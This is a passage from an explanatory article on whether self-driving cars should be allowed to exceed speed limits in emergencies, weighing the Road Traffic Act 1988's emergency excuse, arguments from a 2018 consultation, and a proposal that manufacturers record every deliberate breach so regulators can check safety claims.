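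Using the function only in emergencies would keep the car predictable the rest of the time. Reed and colleagues object that nobody can define in advance which situations qualify, since emergencies are unexpected. But the law already works without a full definition. They quote a section of the Road Traffic Act 1988 on driving off the road, which excuses a driver who was saving life, putting out a fire or "meeting any other like emergency". A court decides afterwards whether the emergency was real. A car's software has to classify the situation beforehand, but a designer could make it cautious by allowing a breach only when the car detects an immediate danger to a person.

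### Safety as an excuse for convenience

A manufacturer has a commercial reason to conclude that breaking a rule was safer, because its customers want to arrive sooner. Even supporters of limited speeding in the 2018 consultation would not allow a car to speed simply because a passenger asked, a condition that Tesla's speed offset would not have met.

A car that can plan ahead also tends to have weaker safety reasons for speeding. Some respondents wanted to let a car briefly exceed a new, lower limit to avoid braking sharply. Going from 60 mph to 30 with gentle braking, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 6.7 seconds and 135 metres. A car that starts braking at the sign speeds for all of that time, but one that has a map or sees the sign early enough can start 135 metres sooner and never speed. Others wanted to let a car exceed the limit to finish overtaking before it meets oncoming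 traffic. Opponents replied that a car which needs to speed to overtake safely shouldn't have pulled out. That is usually right, but a car that has already pulled out may still need to speed if another driver comes round the bend much too fast.

Under the 1988 Act, a driver who claims an emergency has to prove it in court. Regulators could put the same burden on manufacturers by requiring a record of every deliberate breach, including the danger the car detected, the lawful alternatives its software evaluated and the time the breach saved. If most breaches saved time and happened when nobody was in danger, the manufacturer could hardly claim they were for safety.
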